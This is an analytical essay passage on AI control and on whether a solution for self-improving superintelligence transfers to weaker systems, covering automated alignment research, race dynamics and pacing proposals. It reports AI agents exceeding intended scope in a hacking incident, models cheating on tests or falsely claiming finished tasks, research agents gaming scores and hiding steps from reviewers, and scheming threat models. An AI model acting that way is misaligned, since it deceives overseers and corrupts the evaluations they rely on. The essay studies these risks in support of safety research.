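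To show that a solution to the hardest case would also work in the easier ones, AI researchers would need a complete list of the solution's assumptions, which they seldom have. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper on using weak supervisors to bring out the abilities of stronger models, notes that it is often unclear which problems an alignment plan tries to solve and which it assumes away. The paper lists some assumptions behind its own approach, including that moderately superhuman models will be able to solve alignment and that people will have such models for long enough before superintelligence arrives. A plan of this kind needs an AI that is good at research, so a program that controls traffic lights couldn't carry it out, although the program might benefit from the research.

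### A rule that carries over

Yudkowsky suggests that an AI should pause whenever it gains a capability that its programmers have not yet approved. Alternatively, a programmer could watch the AI and press a pause button. Suppose the programmer needs ten minutes to notice a gain and react. If the AI can misuse a new ability within one minute, the programmer presses the button too late, but the automatic pause still works. If the AI needs a month, both work. The automatic pause doesn't rely on the AI improving slowly, so if it works for fast self-improvement, it also works for slow self-improvement.

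A superintelligence that never changes would never trigger the rule, so the rule would hold without making the system safe. Such a system could be dangerous from its first day. A complete solution to the hardest case would also have to keep the first version safe, and the assumptions behind that part would need to be checked separately.

Whether the rule works for weaker systems also depends on how engineers implement it. If they have separate software test the AI after every change, the rule should work at least as well on a weaker system, which would presumably be worse at hiding what it had learned. But if they rely on the AI to detect its own gains, a weaker system might miss them.

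Yudkowsky would also rather let an AI use only the kinds of plan that people have approved than forbid the kinds they know to be bad. This approach should carry over well to weaker AIs too. A superintelligence might think of thousands of new kinds of plan and a weaker AI only a few, but either would have to wait for approval before using any of them.

### A method that relies on the AI's judgment

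Other methods rely on the AI to work out what people want. Under aligned control, for example, Yampolskiy's self-driving car guesses why the passenger wants to stop. A superintelligent car might almost always guess correctly, but a weaker car with the same design might drive on to a rest stop even though the passenger had smelled smoke.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that tries to infer what they want can always do better than one that follows their orders literally. But the robot that infers preferences performs less well if it is wrong about what people care about or how rational they are.

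Suppose a person's orders are right 90 percent of the time. A robot that obeyed 1,000 of them would make 100 mistakes. If robots always acted on their own judgment instead, a superintelligent one that was right 99.9 percent of the time would make only one mistake, and a weaker one that was right 70 percent of the time would make 300, three times as many as if it had obeyed.

The weaker robot could avoid most of these mistakes if it knew how unreliable it was, because it could then obey unless it had strong evidence that the order was wrong. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots might decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience. The designers of a superintelligence might leave out this caution because their system would rarely need it. Engineers who reused the design in a weaker robot would then have to add it.

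Experiments with language models show a similar dependence on ability. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model criticizes its own answers using written principles, revises them, and trains on the revisions. Anthropic used a model with about 52 billion parameters. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, tried the method on one with 8 billion. The share of attacks that produced a harmful answer fell from 71 to 42 percent, but the model's helpfulness score also fell by 9.8 percent, and it sometimes ended an answer by repeating the same polite sentences. Zhang attributes the repetition to the revised answers, many of which contained repeated emojis that the model learned to imitate. The small model also relied on GPT-4o, a much stronger model, to judge which of its answers were better.

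Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that only models with at least 22 billion parameters could avoid harmful answers when told to. The researchers think models of this size can do so because they can follow instructions and have learned complex ideas such as stereotyping and discrimination. Later work suggests that the threshold is not fixed. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that smaller models can do this too. Chacón Menke (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that self-criticism greatly reduced harmful answers in the models based on Llama but helped less in the others.

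Better training can therefore lower the threshold, but a method that needs an ability will always fail in systems that lack it. These experiments are only an analogy for the hardest case, since nobody designed Constitutional AI for a self-improving superintelligence. The weak models also could do far less damage than a superintelligence if the method failed.

In some respects, weaker models are no easier to make safe. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects findings on how risks change with a model's size. Larger models are more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, but better at judging how likely they are to be right. In one study, developers used a lie detector that caught 99 percent of lies, and undetected deception fell from 34 percent in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14 percent in one with 405 billion.

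### Cost and timing

A control method may work on weaker systems but cost too much to use on them. Suppose a superintelligence is safe only if a large computer spends an hour checking each of its answers. That checking would be well worth paying for to get a cure for cancer, but not to correct the spelling in an email. Even after the original research was paid for, each answer would add the cost of another check.

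Canale estimated how the cost of correcting a model changes with its size, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For risky inclinations that the models expressed in their answers, the computing power needed grew roughly as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters. The largest model had 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the correction cost about

144^0.48 ≈ 11 times

as much. If the developers' budget grows in proportion to the size of the model, the correction takes up a share of the smallest model's budget that is about 144/11 ≈ 13 times as large. Small models were cheaper to correct in absolute terms but more expensive for their size.

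The estimate may not hold for much more capable systems, because it comes from simple two-choice tests and the penalty for safety rose more steeply among the larger models. But earlier research also found that safety training can reduce capability more in small models. Training on human feedback made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable, while models with 13 and 52 billion did slightly better on some tests.

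Yampolskiy claims only that people would be able to handle the easier cases, which could be true even if the safeguards were expensive. But a company that can't afford a safeguard will probably leave it out.

A solution may also arrive too late. If the hardest case takes fifty years to solve, people will use weaker AI without that solution in the meantime. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures that people already need. One of its examples is software that predicts where crimes will occur. Police who go to a district record more crime there, and the software then sends even more police. This loop can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. A program far below human-level intelligence can cause this problem.

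The paper also cites METR's investigation of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One AI agent recognized that the attack went beyond what people had intended, but continued because the task seemed impossible otherwise and the other agents were doing the same. A solution that arrives decades later can't undo the harm from such incidents, though it might prevent similar ones.

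### Malicious users and groups of AIs

Yampolskiy's standard requires a controlled AI to withstand hackers and malevolent users, so a full solution would prevent people from misusing the superintelligence itself. But it might do so in a way that a weaker system couldn't copy. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a game theory result by Mattsson and colleagues showing that if an AI can't tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign users also helps the malicious ones. A superintelligence might be able to tell them apart, but a weaker assistant might explain an unfamiliar computer system to a thief as readily as to the company's engineer.

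The owner of a weaker AI may be malicious and could leave the safeguards out. Yampolskiy takes some comfort from the idea that malicious people couldn't fully exploit an AI that nobody can control. If so, solving the control problem would give them a more useful tool, unless the solution also kept them from getting it.

Yampolskiy's analysis covers a single AI, so a solution might assume that no other AI is around. A large group of weak AIs would violate that assumption, even if each one was easy to control alone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes agents that passed standard safety tests and behaved well when researchers questioned them individually, but gave up their own preferences under pressure from a majority. According to the paper, someone could manipulate a single agent in the same way by telling it that most other agents held a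 certain opinion.

In Shen and colleagues' experiments with business proposals, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale than teams built from the same model. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received perfect scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points with all refusals removed. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams did not reliably become as safe as single agents when their members reviewed one another's work or talked in a group chat. Developers who have made each AI safe on its own therefore still have to test the group.

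### The comparison with computational complexity

Yampolskiy's lower bound on the resources that a full solution needs comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Guaranteeing a solution in every case can take far more resources than solving an ordinary case. For example, the simplest version of quicksort, a common sorting method, may need 499,500 comparisons to sort 1,000 names, but it needs only about 11,000 on average. A programmer has to allow for 499,500 only when guaranteeing that any list will be ready on time.

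The hardest case of the control problem similarly sets a minimum cost for solving every case:

cost of solving all cases ≥ cost of solving the hardest case.

An easy case, such as controlling a tic-tac-toe program, may take less work than the hardest case. But solving the hardest case wouldn't necessarily solve the others, and if the solution doesn't carry over, people will have to do further work on them.

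Quicksort sorts every list correctly, and only the time it takes varies, so it works on easy lists as well as hard ones. Controlling a superintelligence and controlling a spam filter, by contrast, are more like two different problems. To show that a solution to one problem also solves another, computer scientists look for a "reduction", a way of translating the second problem into the first.

For example, people can find the middle value in a list by sorting the list and looking halfway down, so finding the middle value reduces to sorting. But multiplication doesn't reduce to chess on an ordinary board. Multiplication is much easier than playing perfect chess, yet a program that plays perfect chess can't multiply two numbers. A reduction also has to be fast, because it is of little use if it takes longer than solving the easy problem directly.

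Yampolskiy uses the language of reductions when he writes that AI control appears to be "Controlled-Superintelligence-complete", meaning roughly that people would need an already controlled superintelligence to bring one under control. He intends this as a reason for despair, but it also suggests how solving the hardest case could help with the easier ones. People with a controlled superintelligence could ask it to design safeguards for weaker systems or to supervise them. Zhang proposes something similar on a small scale, in which a more advanced model checks a small model's revised answers before the small model trains on them.

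Probably the best argument for the transfer claim is that a controlled superintelligence could supervise weaker systems, so the same control method wouldn't have to work on all of them. For example, a weak robot that can't tell what people want could consult a superintelligence that can. But this works only if somebody has already built a superintelligence, which many cautious people would like to avoid, and if the owners of weaker systems accept its supervision. It would also be excessive for a system as simple as a spam filter.

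### Impossibility passes from easy to hard

Let H be the hardest case and E an easier one, and suppose that any solution to H would also solve E. Then

H is solvable ⇒ E is solvable,

which is logically equivalent to

E is unsolvable ⇒ H is unsolvable.

A solution to a hard case would therefore also solve the easier ones, and if an easy case is impossible to solve, so are the harder ones. Someone who can't lift 50 kilograms can't lift 500 either, but most people who can't lift 500 can still lift 10. In the same way, a proof that nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence would leave open whether people can control weaker systems.

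Turing's halting problem, for example, is unsolvable only in general. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Proving Program Termination*, describe tools that try to prove whether a program will eventually stop. Their answers must be correct, but they can return "unknown". Some programs are easy to check. A loop that starts with a positive whole number, subtracts 1 on every pass and ends at zero has to stop, because the number can't keep falling forever without reaching zero. Despite its title, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also accepts that some restricted AI systems may be easy to check.

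*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that worst-case results matter more for advanced AI than for ordinary software, because a capable AI with harmful aims would look for the rare cases where its safeguards fail. But this argument doesn't extend the impossibility results to weaker systems such as a tic-tac-toe program, which can't look for such cases.

Yampolskiy effectively concedes that proving the hardest case unsolvable would leave the easier cases open. He leaves it to future work to determine which of them are solvable, and asks researchers to establish clear boundaries between AI that people can control and AI that they can't. This work would be unnecessary if an unsolvable hardest case meant that the easier ones were unsolvable too. He also suggests replacing a single all-powerful AI with a collection of powerful but narrow ones, which he expects to be easier to control individually.

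He offers a separate argument about AI at human level. Narrow AI has a finite number of choices, so people could in theory find and correct every bad one. General AI has infinitely many, he argues, so some problems will always remain. He doesn't mention self-improvement in this argument. If it were sound, control would be impossible in this easier case, and therefore in the hardest case too.

But a proof can cover infinitely many possibilities. A few lines of algebra can show that a program that doubles whole numbers handles every one of its infinitely many possible inputs correctly. A general AI would be vastly harder to analyse because the situations it faces have much less in common. Yampolskiy would still have to show that no proof could cover them all, which doesn't follow from their number alone.

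A proof that the easier case is impossible applies to the harder case only if the easier case satisfies the assumptions that a solution to the harder one would use. Suppose someone proved that no model with fewer than a billion parameters could understand what people mean by "harm". That would rule out control methods that need this understanding in such small models, but not in a superintelligence. An impossibility that comes from a system's weakness may disappear as the system becomes more capable. By contrast, no machine could obey the order "Disobey!", however intelligent it was.

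## Should the hardest case be tackled first, reached step by step, or put off?

People can study the hardest case long before anyone builds it, and theoretical work is worth starting early, although it may not succeed in time. AI helpers might let people approach the hardest case step by step. They already do well on safety problems whose answers people can check, but nobody has shown that people can rely on them when the answers can't be checked. That is a good reason to put off building a self-improving superintelligence, but waiting works only if rival developers wait too.

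### Looking for failures on paper

In *My research methodology*, Christiano starts with the worst case. He looks for a training method that never produces an AI that strategically deceives its makers and resists correction, no matter how the technology turns out. The method also has to be competitive, so that developers who use it don't fall behind those who don't. His worst case concerns what training might produce, not self-improvement specifically, but a method that met his standard would be a strong candidate for training each successor AI.

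He works by switching between two tasks, proposing a method and telling a story about how it fails:

1. Propose a training method that seems safe.
2. Look for a plausible story in which the method produces a deceptive AI or is too costly to compete.
3. If there is such a story, fill in the details and check whether it contradicts anything known about the world. If it holds up, change the method or drop it.
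4. If there is no such story, describe the method more precisely, which makes failures easier to find, and try again.

This process produced the examples of the faked camera footage and the AI assistants that couldn't detect it. Christiano's next idea was to replace the AI's incomprehensible model of the world with one that people could understand. People would search, with the help of AI assistants, for such a model that also predicted the videos well. They could then use it to check whether anyone was tampering with the cameras.

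He soon found a scenario where this also fails. Suppose the AI models the world as atoms and has learned to read the video off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. Any understandable model would need the same atomic detail to predict the video equally well. Adding facts that people care about, such as whether someone has hacked a camera, would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would tend to leave them out.

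The story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer. Christiano repaired it by supposing that the AI uses a model only somewhat more detailed than human concepts, or just very unlike them, which leads to the same problem. He thinks this version could happen, so he went back to improving the method.

The worst case has some advantages as a research problem. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can use simple, extreme examples, and they don't have to guess what AI will look like in ten years. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that holds up in the worst case at 25 to 50 percent. If the search fails, he expects to learn which simple situations make misalignment seem inevitable, and he would also count a general explanation of why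 alignment is impossible as a success.

His estimate is the chance of finding a method that *looks* safe. He expects convincing arguments and some years in which people try and fail to find a flaw, but not a proof.

The biggest problem with starting from the hardest case is time, because a half-finished theory is of little use if developers build superintelligence first. Christiano himself thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter. He therefore wanted theory and experiments to proceed together, and expected the practical work to take far more effort in the end.

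### Where effort counts most

Researchers also have to consider where their work is most likely to change the outcome. Shlegeris suggests a simple model in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. Let x be the progress people have made on alignment minus the difficulty of the problem, measured in suitable units. The chance of success p then follows an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

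A little extra progress raises p in proportion to

p × (1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half. For example, a piece of work that raises the chance of success from 50 to 52.5 percent would raise a chance of 1 percent only to about 1.1 percent, and a chance of 99 percent only to about 99.1 percent. The work achieves about 25 times as much when the odds are even.

Optimists should therefore prepare for scenarios worse than they expect, and pessimists for better ones. Yudkowsky, a pessimist, makes this point through a security-minded character who won't help a careless project make small improvements because the project is so unlikely to succeed anyway.

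The likelihood of each scenario matters too. Suppose a researcher sees an 80 percent chance of rapid self-improvement, with a 1 percent chance of keeping control, and a 20 percent chance of slow progress, with even odds. The same piece of work adds

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 percentage points

to the overall chance of success if it helps only in the rapid scenario, and

0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 percentage points

if it helps only in the slow one. The less likely scenario is about six times as good a place to work, unless a solution for rapid self-improvement would carry over to the slow case and count in both.

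By this reasoning, someone as pessimistic as Yampolskiy should spend little effort trying to solve the hardest case. But Yampolskiy chose that case to find out whether the control problem has a solution at all. Christiano's 25 to 50 percent is close to the middle of the curve, which helps explain why he thought the gamble worthwhile.

However, nobody has measured the curve. The curve is based on the assumption that progress adds up smoothly, as it might in engineering. Christiano was hoping for the kind of progress found in mathematics, where a problem can look hopeless until somebody solves it.

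### Letting AI do the alignment research

In an essay from a series on how to solve the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith writes that he used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to build an aligned superintelligence. He now considers that the wrong question, because people could first aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the mental work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

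He argues that if people alone could build an aligned superintelligence, they could also build an alignment MVP, since that is no harder, and then use its help for the rest. People might also be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence alone, so the route through the MVP is feasible whenever the direct route is, and perhaps in other cases too. The first step of this argument relies on the more plausible reading of the transfer claim, which concerns what people are able to do.

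Carlsmith also expects AIs that can help with alignment research to arrive in time. An AI that could take control from people could probably do this research at the level of top experts, and would eventually need to do it for its own purposes. The difficulty is getting such an AI to do the research safely and well. It might sabotage the work or withhold its best ideas. Even an honest AI might have too few good examples to learn from, because alignment is a young field.

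Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, turn this kind of bootstrapping into a simple model. They number the AIs in a sequence. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to study Agent N+1, and together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

In a step-by-step approach, Agent N helps developers estimate the probability that its successor, Agent N+1, isn't scheming. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the developers release Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People do less of the research with each generation. The chain has to start with an Agent 0 that isn't scheming, and the hope is that each gap in ability is small enough for the current agents to handle.

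The chain can break in three ways. A scheming agent might sabotage the research. The researchers might fail to make the next agent safe and know it, in which case they can stop. Or they might fail but believe they had succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, focus on this last possibility and assume no sabotage.

### Errors that nobody planted

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or getting code to run, have clear standards of success. Others depend on judgment, and people's judgment on some of these is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through a medium called the aether. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them.

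Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains many difficult tasks of this kind. One is to judge what indirect evidence reveals about how a powerful AI would behave when it could do real harm. Such evidence includes honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker systems.

They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. It takes five tests, which an honest agent always passes and a schemer passes 30 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that an agent which passes all five is scheming is

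(0.2 × 0.3⁵) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.06 percent.

If all five share one blind spot, so that a schemer passes either all of them or none, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 7 percent.

The second figure is more than a hundred times the first, although the test results are the same and every researcher reported them correctly. The only mistake was treating the tests as independent.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes would be harder to find in research by AI:

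- **Training for approval.** Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones that people miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Reviewers may not think to look for such things.
- **Shared origins.** Copies of one agent have the same parameters and training data, so their errors are more alike than those of different people.
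- **Volume.** An assessment may draw on far more studies than anyone can compare, with hidden connections between them.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** People can't find the error in an argument they are unable to follow.

Current models already make errors of this general kind. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29 percent of samples. People can still catch most of these errors fairly easily, but the tasks are getting harder to check.

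Carlsmith proposes starting with the research that people can evaluate best. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, in which experiments expose mistakes, and some of it allows formal proof. AI could do much of this work and use it to test methods for supervising the rest, which he calls conceptual research. He also points out that the same evaluation problems hold back AI in other fields, so companies have commercial reasons to solve them.

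The two sides agree on which tasks are hard but differ on how far the easier research can support the harder judgments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that scientists can usually recover from errors by trying again, whereas an overconfident safety assessment could lead people to release a misaligned AI before anyone noticed the mistake. Carlsmith's plan would reduce this danger by testing supervision methods on weaker systems first, but somebody would still have to judge whether the results apply to a stronger one.

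Conitzer doubts that people can hand alignment research over to AI completely. If an AI does all further research, creating that AI is the last alignment work people do, and they have to get it right without knowing which dangers the AI will face. He compares relying on such a process to a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass at the end of a football game, but would still rather have it than nothing if self-improvement is going to start anyway.

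### What automated researchers have achieved

Anthropic ran an early test of this approach in April 2026. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is also the situation people would be in with a superintelligence. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings. The score was the share of a performance gap that they closed:

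(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, a result of 70 percent would close half the gap.

Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The experiment measured success against known correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a superintelligence on questions that people can't settle.

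In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten familiar faults to correct, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, and use it to train a small model for about half an hour. The agents could not simply copy a stronger model's behavior, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

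Each fault had three to five tests, and a method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each test, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero. A further test, hidden from the agents, checked whether the improvement was real.

The leading methods beat the untrained model on the unseen test for all ten faults. The methods the researchers checked further also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They held up in nearly all comparisons when another AI probed the models in conversation. The gains did not carry over when the agents had only one test to improve on, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

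Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

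Another experiment closely resembled a step in the model of Bowkis and colleagues. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. With only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model scored close to the released version on the same ten faults, though those scores don't cover faults that nobody had thought to measure.

Some agents also cheated, and Chen and colleagues excluded the runs in which they detected it, about 38 of the 1,601 they monitored (2.4 percent). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Monitoring can't measure how many agents cheated undetected, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about those cases.

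These experiments are good evidence for the part of Carlsmith's plan in which AI does research that people can measure. They provide little evidence about the part that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that they chose faults with public tests partly because automating that work is comparatively safe.

Bootstrapping therefore depends on whether good behavior learned on problems that people can judge carries over to problems they can't. Anthropic's other findings from 2026 are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct nearly disappeared on a test with fictional dilemmas, even though the training was quite different from the test. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the score but made no difference in separate audits. In December,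 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Teaching a model the reasons for good behavior may work better than training it on examples, but nobody yet knows how to predict how far either will generalize.

### Does success only raise the stakes?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that bootstrapping might make matters worse if it works only for a while. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse.

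They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. They ask which premise readers would reject. The puzzle bears directly on bootstrapping, where every successful generation leads to a stronger one.

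Most people would reject the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would then have to improve faster than the danger grows, but every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Safety also needs precision, whereas a powerful system can do harm almost at random. And if AI improves both safety and the power to do harm, the balance between them may fluctuate, so that one bad moment late in the process is enough for disaster.

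Their argument keeps some force even if failure isn't certain. They count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one all eight billion. If safety measures replaced a certain early failure with a chance q of a late one, they would reduce the expected number of deaths only if

q < 10,000 / 8,000,000,000,

or about one in 800,000.

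But this calculation assumes that the early failure prevents the late one. If developers carried on as before, the world would suffer the early disaster and still face the later risk. An early failure helps only if people respond by making AI safer or by stopping. If they make it safer, they are using safety measures after all. And if they are willing to stop, they could stop before 10,000 people die.

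### Must anyone build it?

Yampolskiy's premise that people will eventually face the hardest case gives no date, so it allows for a long delay. It is also a prediction about what people will do, and whether the hardest case arrives depends on how strongly developers are tempted to start it. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that someone would start the process, the chance that nobody had done so after fifty years would be about 36 percent. With a yearly chance of 0.2 percent, the chance that nobody had done so would be about 90 percent.

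Conitzer analyses this temptation as a game. Two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes an expected damage of r to each player. Neither gains anything from the other's project. If both start, the damage to each depends on whether the risks add up. If each project could go wrong in its own way, they might add up to 2r. If such projects either always end in disaster or never do, a second project makes no difference and the damage is still r.

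The table shows the results for two levels of risk. Conitzer works out three of the rows, and the second row follows from the same formulas.

| Damage r | Do the risks add up? | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts | Best choice for a selfish player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 each | 1/4 for the one who starts, −3/4 for the other | 0 | Start, whatever the other does |
| 3/4 | No | 1/4 each | 1/4 for the one who starts, −3/4 for the other | 0 | Start, whatever the other does |
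| 3/2 | Yes | −2 each | −1/2 for the one who starts, −3/2 for the other | 0 | Hold back, whatever the other does |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 each | −1/2 for the one who starts, −3/2 for the other | 0 | Do the same as the other |

The first row is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players start and both end up worse off than if neither had. In the second row, both start and both gain. In the third, even a selfish player would be foolish to start, because they would lose 3/2 and gain only 1.

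In the last row, neither player would start alone, but each would start if the other did. Conitzer compares this to two neighbors who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbor lights candles and the house is flammable, it will burn down anyway, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. He finds it odd that anyone would be in this position, since not lighting candles seems the natural starting point. Perhaps the neighbors had always lit tiny candles, and carried on out of habit when the shops began to sell only huge ones.

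Expectations decide the outcome in the flammable house. Let p be the chance that the other player starts. A player who starts gets −1/2 in any case, and one who holds back gets −3/2 × p on average. Holding back is better if

p < 1/3.

Each player therefore has to be more than two-thirds confident that the other will wait. Inspections could provide that confidence, though a promise might not.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions about risk. If a second project adds a fraction k of the first one's damage, a selfish player gains 1 − k × r by starting after the other player has. When r is 3/2, this gain is positive as long as k is below two-thirds. So even if the risks overlap only partly, fear of the other player can lead both into a race that neither would have begun alone.

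The model simplifies the real situation. There are more than two real developers, and they may disagree about r. One who thinks the risk is small will start self-improvement whatever the others believe. Self-improvement also doesn't begin at a single moment, although Conitzer notes that people could make the decision sharper by agreeing on a clear red line. Still, the game counts against the idea that competition makes the hardest case inevitable. Competition has that effect only for some values of r, and nobody knows the real value.

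Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would use threats to change the incentives in the race, which they don't believe voluntary pauses can stop. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to achieve dominance or slip out of control, by cyberattack or even by striking data centers, and they think fear of this could hold everyone back. In Conitzer's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1/4 by starting, so an expected loss of more than 1/4 from sabotage would deter a player from starting. This would be a dangerous way to delay the race, because rivals would have to see what is going on in each other's laboratories and judge correctly when to attack.

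### Waiting periods and thresholds

A red line for self-improving AI needs a definition, and nobody has agreed on one. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, has started an $875,000 project on self-improving AI because developers and governments lack agreed signals for when such behavior should trigger closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, the institute's head of AI security research, discusses how to distinguish true self-improvement from routine AI development. "AI helps to build the next AI" would be useless as a threshold because that already happens every day, while "AI builds its successor with no human involvement" might come too late, since a company could keep one person involved to approve whatever the AI proposed.

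A waiting period doesn't need such a definition. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, he proposed legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). After training a new leading model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for internal AI research. He compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

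Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time. As worded, the commitment would let Anthropic use the new model for safety research immediately, which could give that work a small head start in each generation.

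A waiting period would have a modest effect on the overall pace. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI might develop. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

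Olle Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50. After reading the new plan, he puts the figure at 85. Even if six more generations of Claude followed the start of self-improvement, which he considers optimistic, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

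Besides adding to the total delay, a wait gives overseers time to examine each model before it starts shaping the next. Sixty days is enough for a serious examination, but 14 probably isn't. METR's visit to Anthropic, which didn't even include a safety review, lasted more than five times as long as the 14-day wait.

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In its June essay, Anthropic said that it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also need a way to detect cheating, and a training run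 is much easier to hide than a missile silo. One company could pause alone immediately, but that would mainly change which developer leads.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction, but he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

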